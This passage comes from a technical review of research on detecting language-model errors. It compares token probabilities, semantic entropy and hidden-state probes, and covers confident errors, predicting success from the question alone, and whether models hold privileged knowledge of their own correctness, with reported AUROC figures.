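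The probes have fared worse. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a wrong answer, and on one of these a program that only compared the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98. On HaluBench, which lacks this flaw, two probes trained on labelled answers reached about 0.91, while semantic entropy probes did little better than chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

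However, this test puts semantic entropy probes at a disadvantage. Each collection has one set of labels for all the models, so the models were apparently reading answers written by other systems. A model's uncertainty about a question is weak evidence of whether another system's answer is right, whereas a probe trained on answers labelled right or wrong can learn to judge the text.

Token probabilities can even mislead when a model reasons at length. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested several measures based on them for detecting errors in models' reasoning, and none of the reported measures had an AUROC above 0.70. For a small Qwen model in its "thinking" mode, the highest token entropy in the text had an AUROC of 0.308, which means the model tended to be less uncertain in faulty reasoning than in sound reasoning.

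### Wrong answers that stay the same

All these methods depend on how strongly a model's probability concentrates on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. They therefore fail to detect confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, contains many questions that a model may answer wrongly with confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sampled five answers to each question. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, both close to zero, and it separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58. Probes on the hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.92. Part of that advantage may come from the wording of the answers, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached 0.69 on TruthfulQA from wording alone.

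Confident errors are also common when a system looks up documents before it answers. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) reports that with five samples and a standard search method, at least 59% of wrong answers came with no disagreement among the samples. Even with 20 samples, 68% of the errors on one set of multi-step questions showed no disagreement, presumably because every sample started from the same misleading passages.

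A model can make a confident error even when it can recall the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then put them in other harmless prompts that led it to make mistakes. The model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of these mistakes. Their earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), gives examples of such errors with both high token probability and low semantic entropy. To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues steered their hidden states towards correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions that the model could answer, but less than 8% on questions that it couldn't.

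### Errors that resemble correct recall

A probe could catch confident errors that sampling misses if those errors left a distinctive trace in the model's hidden states. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that many leave no such trace. In their example, a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together, and the model may use this association both when it makes that error and when it correctly answers that he studied there. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have made a similar error when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper in his field.

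The researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. For each answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the end of the prompt, and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. A large change means the answer depended on what the model associates with the name. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

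They then tested how well various detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the name's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
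| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. They also trained Llama to decline questions. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but it also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

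Some of the resemblance comes from how the researchers selected associated errors. They chose errors that depended strongly on the name, and this dependence is one of the main differences between correct answers and other errors. They acknowledge this and point to evidence that does not depend on attention. For example, the hidden states for the names were about as long in associated errors as in correct answers, but up to 5% shorter in unassociated errors. Each probe had only 2,000 training examples, and the best still did better than chance on associated errors, so a better probe might detect more of these errors.

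Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors in this test, but they were concentrated among well-known people. They made up 29% of errors in the top third of the researchers' popularity scale and about 1% in the bottom third. Users who mostly ask about famous people would therefore see them more often than the overall figure suggests.

### Confident errors in calculations

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, obtained a more encouraging result than Cheang and colleagues on a different task. Three models read extracts from company filings and calculated figures such as a percentage change. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong. The table shows how well different signals separated right from wrong among the confident answers to FinQA, the larger of two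 question sets.

| Model | Best single output signal | Output signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.755 |

The output signals were token probabilities and the model's own verdict on whether its answer was true. The probe's advantage was largest when the model found the right figures but calculated wrongly, or when it got the sign wrong, and smaller when it used the wrong figures.

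Both results could be right. Cheang and colleagues' models had to recall a fact from a name alone, while Wang's had the facts in front of them and wrote out their reasoning, so a miscalculation could leave traces that a false association does not. Wang's result is also limited, because the second question set had too few confident errors to establish an advantage, and a probe trained on one set usually did worse on the other than that set's own output signals.

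The probe's AUROC of 0.766 should be compared with about 0.63, not with the chance level of 0.5. In a pilot, Wang fitted the same kind of probe to a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. That network had learned nothing, but the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.625 from features of the text that survive random processing.

### What hidden states add to the output

A probe with a high score is also less useful than its score suggests if other signals already catch the same errors. Suppose that, out of 100 wrong answers, low token probability flags 80, a probe flags 75, and both flag 72. Adding the probe to token probability then catches only three more errors.

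Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this added value directly:

gain = AUROC(output and hidden states) − AUROC(output)

The researchers used two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, a model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gave its identifier from a public catalogue. The other task was a multiple-choice test. For each task, they trained five classifiers on different kinds of information: the answer, its format, its text, the question, and confidence signals that included token probabilities and agreement among samples. Another classifier combined the five scores. The researchers then added a sixth score, from a probe on the model's hidden states, and retrained the combining classifier.

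| Model and task | Output | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The probe alone did much better on the open-ended task, but it added far less to the output classifiers there, partly because they had left little room for improvement. In every row, adding the hidden states closed between 14% and 17% of the gap to a perfect score. A version of the probe adapted to the open-ended task raised Qwen's gain to 0.004, or 39% of the gap.

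The output classifiers also had an unusual advantage on that task, because they could partly learn a list of invented identifiers. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier missing from the catalogue, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness passed. The same invented identifiers could appear in both the training and the test data, and a classifier given only the identifier reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The gain of 0.004 may therefore understate what hidden states would add for questions whose answers were not in the detector's training data.

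The multiple-choice results show how much the gain depends on the baseline. When Li and colleagues removed the confidence signals, Qwen's gain rose from 0.029 to 0.257, because the output classifiers' AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.568 while the complete detector's fell only from 0.849 to 0.825. For Llama, giving the output classifiers the full text of the response rather than only the chosen option reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

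The same effect may explain part of Wang's larger advantage. Wang's combined output signals included neither the text of the answer nor agreement among samples. The models wrote out their reasoning, so a text classifier might have spotted some of the faulty calculations. Across all of Llama's answers to FinQA, not just the confident ones, agreement among the eight samples had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.764 for the probe.

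Question difficulty can also inflate a probe's score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass text through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions of success that already accounted for question difficulty. However, they could still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty alone cannot do.

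## Predicting success from the question alone

Token probabilities and agreement among samples are available only after a model has written something, but the model computes hidden states for every token of the question before it starts to answer. If the state at the end of a question predicts whether the answer will be right, a developer can pass a hard question to a stronger model or a person before the first model answers it wrongly.

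### Training a model to output P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, picking tokens partly at random, and marked every answer. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. The prediction that best fits these labels is 20/30, or 0.67, so the model learns to estimate its own success rate. The prediction comes from an extra output at the question's last token, which was trained together with the rest of the model's weights.

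These labels also count lucky guesses as correct. A model that picks a number at random when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would get a label of about 0.75.

The researchers then tested the predictor on subjects it wasn't trained on. They trained one version only on trivia and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, short Python functions and story completion. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the AUROC, which measures ranking, and the Brier score, which also depends on calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model usually answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a predictor that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

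| Questions | AUROC (trivia only) | Brier (trivia only) | AUROC (four tasks) | Brier (four tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia version ranked arithmetic problems even better than trivia questions, but its probabilities were poor. Training on arithmetic improved the ranking only a little but cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On story completion, the trivia version gave low probabilities to nearly everything and did worse than always predicting 0.5. Its GSM8K score of 0.200 overstates how well it predicted, because the model failed most of these problems and low probabilities were usually right. The four-task version ranked GSM8K problems better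 but was overconfident about them. A cut-off chosen on trivia would make the model decline far too many questions on some subjects, even where the ranking was good.

P(IK) also changed when the prompt included extra information, although the training questions came without any. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when the researchers put an encyclopaedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On GSM8K, the beginning of a correct solution raised P(IK), a flawed solution raised it less, and a solution to a different problem lowered it.

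Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model, so their results do not show whether the information was already in its hidden states. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, left the weights unchanged and fitted P(IK) probes to the last layer of eight Llama and Gemma models. To find the source of the probe's estimate, they replaced the tokens of a name with zeros, restored the original hidden states one location at a time, and recorded both this estimate and the probability of the correct answer. For a question about the religion of the politician Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, both recovered at almost the same locations. The two usually moved together on other questions that require recalling a fact, so the confidence that the probe measures probably arises from the recall process itself.

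One exception recurred. For example, when the researchers restored the word "Google" in a question about who owns Google Street View, the model became less likely to answer "Google", but the probe's estimate rose. Teplica and colleagues also excluded questions that the model got confidently wrong, since these have no correct recall to trace.

### The difference between two averages

Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a single direction in the hidden states predicts success. They gave a model a question, recorded the hidden state h at its last token, let the model answer with its most probable tokens, and marked the answer. They then averaged the hidden states for questions the model went on to answer correctly (μ_right) and for the others (μ_wrong). The probe is the difference between these averages:

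w = μ_right − μ_wrong

To score a new question, they measured how far its hidden state lies along w from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers. The model correctly answers questions with states (4, 6) and (6, 6), and incorrectly answers questions with states (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages of the two groups are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Their difference, w, is (3, 4), which has length 5, and their midpoint is (3.5, 4). A new question with state (4, 5) scores (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.1, so the probe predicts success. A question with state (6, 1) scores (2.5 × 3 − 3 × 4)/5 = −0.9, so the probe predicts failure, because the low second number outweighs the high first one.

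Unlike most probes, this one has no weights to tune beyond the two averages. The researchers chose it to test whether a simple direction exists, though a more flexible probe might have scored higher. They used 10,000 trivia questions to choose a layer. The AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of each model.

### Transfer from trivia to other questions

The six models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained each probe on trivia questions and tested it on questions about the birth years of notable people, the countries cities are in and Olympic gold medals, as well as on one-step sums and GSM8K.

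For comparison, they trained a predictor on the same trivia questions and marks, but gave it only a separate OpenAI model's embedding of the question's text. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe on hidden states | Predictor from question text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
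| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| One-step sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text predictor did better than the probe for five of the six models. It had apparently learned which kinds of trivia question are hard, and much of this did not carry over to other subjects. The probe did better for every model on birth years (by 6 to 13 percentage points) and on cities (by 7 to 22). On medals, the probe did better by 20 points for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, and by 1 to 6 points for four others, but it did worse by 4 points for Qwen 2.5 7B.

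The probe worked well when trained on only 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the results from the full set of 48,540. The variety of the questions seems to matter more than their number. Directions fitted to narrower sets often failed to transfer. Most of these directions were nearly at right angles to one another, although those for cities and birth years were more alike.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt told them to give an answer in a fixed format. The questions that got this reply had the lowest scores on the trivia direction, lower than questions the models answered incorrectly. For example, one of the lowest-scoring questions for Mistral 7B was about the birth year of an obscure German royal named Victoria, and the model replied that it didn't know. The correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and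 Albert Einstein. The question about A. A. Milne also scored high, but the model got his birth year wrong by a decade.

The direction may therefore reflect confidence as much as correctness. Part of its link to abstention comes from the labelling, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they fitted the probe. But the labelling cannot explain why "I don't know" replies scored lower than other wrong answers on question sets that were not used to fit the probe. The link is still a correlation, because the researchers did not change the hidden states to see whether the model would abstain more often.

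### Why the trivia probe fails on word problems

Kadavath and colleagues found that transfer improved with model size, but the trivia probe failed on GSM8K even with a large model. Its AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B was 0.499, the lowest of the six. Arithmetic itself cannot be the obstacle, since the same probe did well on one-step sums. A typical GSM8K problem takes several steps. For example, one asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, so the model has to calculate the 24 sold in May before it can add.

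Success on such a problem may depend on steps that the model has not yet taken when the probe reads the question. Alternatively, the hidden state may already predict success, but along a different direction from the one for trivia. In the two-number example, suppose word problems that the model will get right have states near (7.5, 1), and those it will get wrong have states near (−0.5, 7). These points are far apart, but both score 0 on the trivia direction, so the trivia probe cannot separate the two groups. A probe fitted to word problems would separate them easily.

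Fitting the probe to GSM8K itself is therefore a direct test. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did this, the probe classified 65% to 67% of held-out problems correctly, compared with 50% for the probe fitted to trivia. They appear to have weighted right and wrong answers equally, so guessing would also give 50%. The trivia probe was right on 67% to 75% of trivia questions, so the signal for word problems was only a little weaker.

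Their prompt also gave the models little chance to make mistakes in written steps, because its examples showed only a number as the answer. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems. In this experiment, the steps not yet taken when the question ended would mostly be calculations inside the model before it answered.

Later studies found stronger signals when they trained probes on mathematics from the start. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) read hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any working. Linear probes predicted success with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.79 for two small Qwen models specialised in mathematics, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for a predictor based on the words in the question. The researchers also used the probes to choose among several models for each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and matched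 the strongest model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost.

The same holds for programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicts whether a model's first program will pass its tests. Longer prompts tend to be harder, so the researchers also subtracted the part of each hidden state that could be predicted from prompt length.

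Mathematical tasks may also share a direction that predicts success. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K worked nearly as well on olympiad problems as one trained on those problems, and the loss was slightly larger when transferring from olympiad problems to GSM8K. The GSM8K probe read the model's states during its reasoning, when the model could still stop and abstain. The version of P(IK) trained on four tasks ranked GSM8K problems much better than the version trained only on trivia, although neither was trained on GSM8K. Broader training apparently makes the predictor rely less on features specific to trivia.

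Similar failures occur when researchers probe finished answers. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a probe trained on common misconceptions did worse than guessing on HaluEval, a set of questions with passages and answers, with an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47. A probe fitted to HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the original. Such a high score may partly reflect the wording of the answers, but as on GSM8K, the original probe failed to transfer and a refitted one succeeded. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports directions that separate true from false statements in every domain tested. After removing these, the researchers still found directions in the same hidden states that worked in only one domain.

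The choice of layer could also explain some of the failure. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were almost perfect from the early or middle layers for simple facts, such as Paris being in France, but worked only in later layers for equations. The direction learned from simple facts also generalised poorly to statements that needed several calculations. A layer chosen using trivia questions might therefore be too early for mathematics.

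In the GSM8K test, however, choosing a better layer helped only modestly. With the best layer for GSM8K, the trivia direction's AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.499 to 0.625, and the highest AUROC for any of the six models was 0.678. The best layer for the 70B model was also much earlier than the one chosen on trivia (32 instead of 76), the opposite of what Poulis and colleagues' result would suggest.

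### What the working adds

If a model samples its tokens, even an ideal probe on the question can't perfectly predict which attempts will succeed. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. In 100 attempts, one per problem, it would get about 45 easy and 25 hard problems right, and 5 easy and 25 hard problems wrong. A probe that output the exact success rate for each problem would still have an AUROC of only 0.74, because it would give the same score to successful and failed attempts at equally hard problems.

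A probe that reads hidden states during the reasoning can exceed this limit, because two attempts at the same question start from the same state but then diverge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested this on logic puzzles, with a probe that read the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The test used only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Across 73 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the visible text contained much of this information. The result on GSM8K was unclear because the model was right 95% of the time, which left few pairs to compare.

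Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, measured how much prediction improves as a model works. They asked two models to solve mathematics problems step by step, balanced the data so that half the answers were right, and trained a separate probe for each of several points in the solution. The table shows the percentage of attempts each predictor classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The text predictor is BERT, an older language model that read only the question.

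| Model and problems | Question text | Hidden state before any working | Hidden state after the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, algebra | 53.5 | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, olympiads | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-7B, algebra | 60.1 | 64.7 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B, school exams | 65.5 | 67.1 | 71.4 |
| Mistral-7B, olympiads | 68.8 | 71.8 | 75.9 |

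The last column is much higher than the one before it only for algebra, as we would expect if success there depended mainly on steps taken after reading the question. Most of Mistral's gain on algebra came in the final tenth of the text, which usually contains the answer. On the other problems, the model's state at the end of the question was nearly as informative as its state at the end of the solution.

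Medical questions may behave more like the algebra problems. *HARISSA* (2026) also found that hidden states predict correctness better after an answer than before it, with the smallest gap on a set of reasoning puzzles. A classifier given only the question reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these puzzles but 0.53 on medical exam questions, so the puzzles' difficulty was much easier to detect from their text.

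For models trained to reason at length, success depends more on what happens after they read the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with an adjustable level of reasoning. When they raised the level from low to high, the model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe on the question fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at the high level, so part of the signal may remain in a form that a linear probe misses. But the network predicted success rates poorly on another set of problems.

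Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also found that prediction improved during long reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.69 after the first step to 0.85 after the full solution. For an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was already 0.79 after the first step and 0.80 at the end, while a classifier given only the words of the first step scored 0.59. The probe could also separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem in three of four ordinary models. It could not do so in the reasoning model, although only 14 problems had both kinds of attempt. The probe's AUROC for that model may therefore have risen partly because the difficulty of a problem becomes clearer as the model works on it.

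*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) compared tracking the probe's score throughout the reasoning with reading it once. On new sets of mathematics problems, it found no benefit from tracking for five Qwen and DeepSeek models, but it did find a benefit for Google's Gemma-4 31B. Across the seven models tested, the gain was larger where a single reading worked poorly.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured directly how many failures were likely from the start. They gave hard mathematics problems to two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and let them reason at length. For each wrong solution, they returned to many points along the way, including the bare problem, and had the model continue from each point at least eight times. They could then sort the failures into three types:

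- capability gaps, where at most about 10% of continuations succeeded from any point, including the bare problem;
- single-step failures, where success was possible until a particular step, such as a sign error, and then fell below that level for good;
- near misses, where the model could still have succeeded to the end.

More than half of the failures were capability gaps. In these cases the question alone nearly determined the outcome, so a probe on the question could in principle have predicted it. The other failures depended on what the model wrote. This proportion would probably differ on easier problems, where a model has fewer capability gaps.

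A probe given the entire solution still missed many failures of every type. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, only slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier based on text features, such as how often the model checked its work or changed course. For the larger model, the probe rated success at least as likely as failure for 81% of single-step failures and 47% of near misses, and it missed capability gaps about as often as single-step failures. Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, but none of their individual probes did better than a rule that always predicted a late step using only the solution's length.

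## Whether the signal is self-knowledge or general difficulty

A probe that reads only the question could predict success by learning which questions are hard for language models in general. Its predictions would still be useful, but a developer could get them without the model's hidden states, for instance by asking another model. Such predictions would not show that the model has privileged knowledge, meaning knowledge that other models' hidden states lack.

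### Predicting errors from the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a classifier could predict from the question alone whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier's only input was a list of numbers that a sentence encoder produced from each question. The encoder had 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets.

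A classifier that predicts whether Llama will answer correctly could use clues that have little to do with what Llama knows. On the trivia set Mintaka, Llama got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with numerical answers, partly because a guess between two options is often right. Another set, ParaRel, accepts only one answer to each question. It gives Daniel Bernoulli's field as physics, so the answer "mathematics" counts as wrong even though he worked in both. A classifier can learn that answers about people's fields are often marked wrong, regardless of what Llama knows about Bernoulli.

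To reduce such clues, Seo and colleagues trained their classifiers on some ParaRel subjects and tested them on others. The encoder's AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.576, and the AUROC of a probe on Llama's hidden states fell from 0.888 to 0.703. The probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13, which the researchers attribute to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. But on a dataset that asks for longer explanations, the same control reduced the lead from 0.15 to 0.07.

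This lead is only a rough estimate of privileged knowledge. Llama represents a question in much more detail than a tiny encoder does, so its hidden states may contain signs of general difficulty that the encoder misses. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 in the test on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text and 0.641 for a classifier based on its words. But the language model that read the same text did about as well as the probe. A fair test of privileged knowledge therefore needs another large language model as the baseline.

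### One predictor for many models

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a test covering many academic and professional subjects. One version of the predictor received only the question and the name of the model that would answer it. The other also received that model's answer. The table shows the AUROCs.

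| Predictor | Qwen's success, question only | Llama's success, question only | Qwen's success, answer shown | Llama's success, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting Llama's success, and it was much worse than Qwen when the answer was shown. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Qwen answered 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama answered 78.3%. They conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness.

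The question-only results are consistent with a little self-knowledge. Averaging over both models cancels out most of the difference in their strength, and the average AUROC was 0.755 when a model predicted its own success and 0.743 when it predicted the other model's. For a smaller pair of Qwen and Llama models, the averages were 0.729 and 0.720. These differences could be due to chance.

When the predictors saw the answer, the order reversed, with averages of 0.813 for predicting a model's own success and 0.830 for predicting the other model's. This is probably because a model tends to find its own wrong answer plausible when it rereads it, while a different model may not.

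Xiao and colleagues also trained a single Qwen3-8B model to judge the answers of eight models, and compared it with eight separate copies that each learned to judge one. The shared predictor was right 82.9% of the time on average, against 80.7% for the separate ones, and it did better for every model, including Qwen3-8B. It also did better than a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini at judging that model's answers (0.876 against 0.853), although its own training data included none of them. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the models' names from the prompt lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor had learned therefore applied to any model.

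However, the shared predictor had eight times as many training examples as each separate one, and it could compare each answer with its own knowledge of the subject. Its success shows that general information is very useful for predicting errors, but it does not rule out a smaller private signal.

### Comparing models where they differ

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for that private signal with probes. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, treating each in turn as the target whose success they wanted to predict:

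1. The target model answers a set of questions, and a program marks the answers.
2. The researchers train a probe to predict these marks from the target's own hidden states at the end of each question. This is the self-probe.
3. They train peer probes to predict the same marks from the hidden states of other models that read the same questions.
4. They compare the self-probe with the best peer probe, first on all the test questions and then only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

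Three of the question sets tested factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). The main results are AUROCs averaged over several layers.

On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. In mathematics, peer probes did as well for all three targets. On factual questions, only Gemma's self-probe beat the best peer probe, and the margin was small. But Gemma's hidden states usually predicted the other models' success best too, so Gemma may just represent questions better than the others.

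Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was obscuring private information. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. An invented example with 1,000 questions shows the effect. The peer detector predicts perfectly which questions the peer will get right but has no information specific to the target. The self detector has imperfect information about the target and predicts its success correctly 80% of the time.

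| Outcome | Questions | Correct predictions by peer detector | Correct predictions by self detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Both models wrong | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Only the target right | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Only the peer right | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

Both detectors are 80% accurate on the full set, so that figure doesn't show that one has information about the target that the other lacks. The difference appears only in the 200 questions where the models differ.

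The researchers trained their probes on all kinds of questions and tested them on questions that either the target or the peer answered correctly, but not both. If they had trained only on the questions used for testing, the peer's failure would always have meant the target's success, so a peer probe could have scored well by detecting whether the peer would succeed and predicting the opposite for the target.

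On factual questions where the models differed, the self-probe beat the best peer probe for all three models on all three sets. The advantage was only about 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC, or about 5% of the gap between the peer probe's AUROC and a perfect score. Both probes performed close to chance. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 for the self-probe and 0.50 for the best peer probe.

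In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even on questions where the models differed, and on GSM1K they often did worse. GSM1K had only 142 to 216 such questions per pair of models, but MATH had more than 2,500. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a math problem's difficulty depends mainly on its structure, which any capable model can represent. But their probes read only the question, so they could not detect private information that arises while a model works on the problem.

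### Where the private signal appears

On factual questions, self-probes in the early layers performed the same as peer probes or slightly worse. They became reliably better from about layer 10 to 15, and their advantage grew towards the later layers. When the test included a fourth model, the advantage for the original three models was 0.03 to 0.08 AUROC at the best layer. This pattern would make sense if the signal came from recalling the fact, since recall depends on what each model has stored and takes place over many layers.

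Much of what the self-probes detected came from the names and nouns in the question. The researchers replaced each question with "This text discusses" followed by those words, and trained new probes on the resulting hidden states. On the factual sets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On GSM1K they did no better than guessing, because words like "savings account" barely help predict how hard a sum is.

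The researchers added a fourth model, Qwen-3-32B, to check whether the results hold for larger models. Its self-probe had no advantage on the full factual sets. On questions where the models differed, it had a small advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA (0.022 and 0.015) but none on Mintaka. Qwen-3-32B also provided a stronger peer for comparison with the smaller models. Their self-probes still had an advantage on factual questions, but on Mintaka it remained statistically significant only for Llama.

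The questions on which models differ are unlike the training questions and tend to be harder, so a self-probe might do better on them only because it copes better with unusual questions. Against this objection, Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions should weaken both kinds of probe equally, but the peer probes weakened more.

Selecting these questions also puts peer probes at a disadvantage, which that reply doesn't address. If a peer probe relies partly on signs of the peer's own success, these questions will mislead it, as the zeros in the table illustrate. The 5% gain therefore overstates how much a self-probe would help on ordinary questions. The gain is still evidence of privileged knowledge, because a peer's hidden states could mislead the probe in this way only if they contained information specific to the peer.

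Different models may represent such information in similar ways. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a correctness probe trained on one model can work on another if both models' hidden states are expressed relative to shared reference points. On trivia, the transferred probe's AUROC was at most 1.5 percentage points below that of a probe trained on the second model. On mathematics, it was 3.8 points lower, at 0.780. The transferred probe still uses the second model's own hidden states as input, so its success is compatible with privileged knowledge.

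### Facts that few models know

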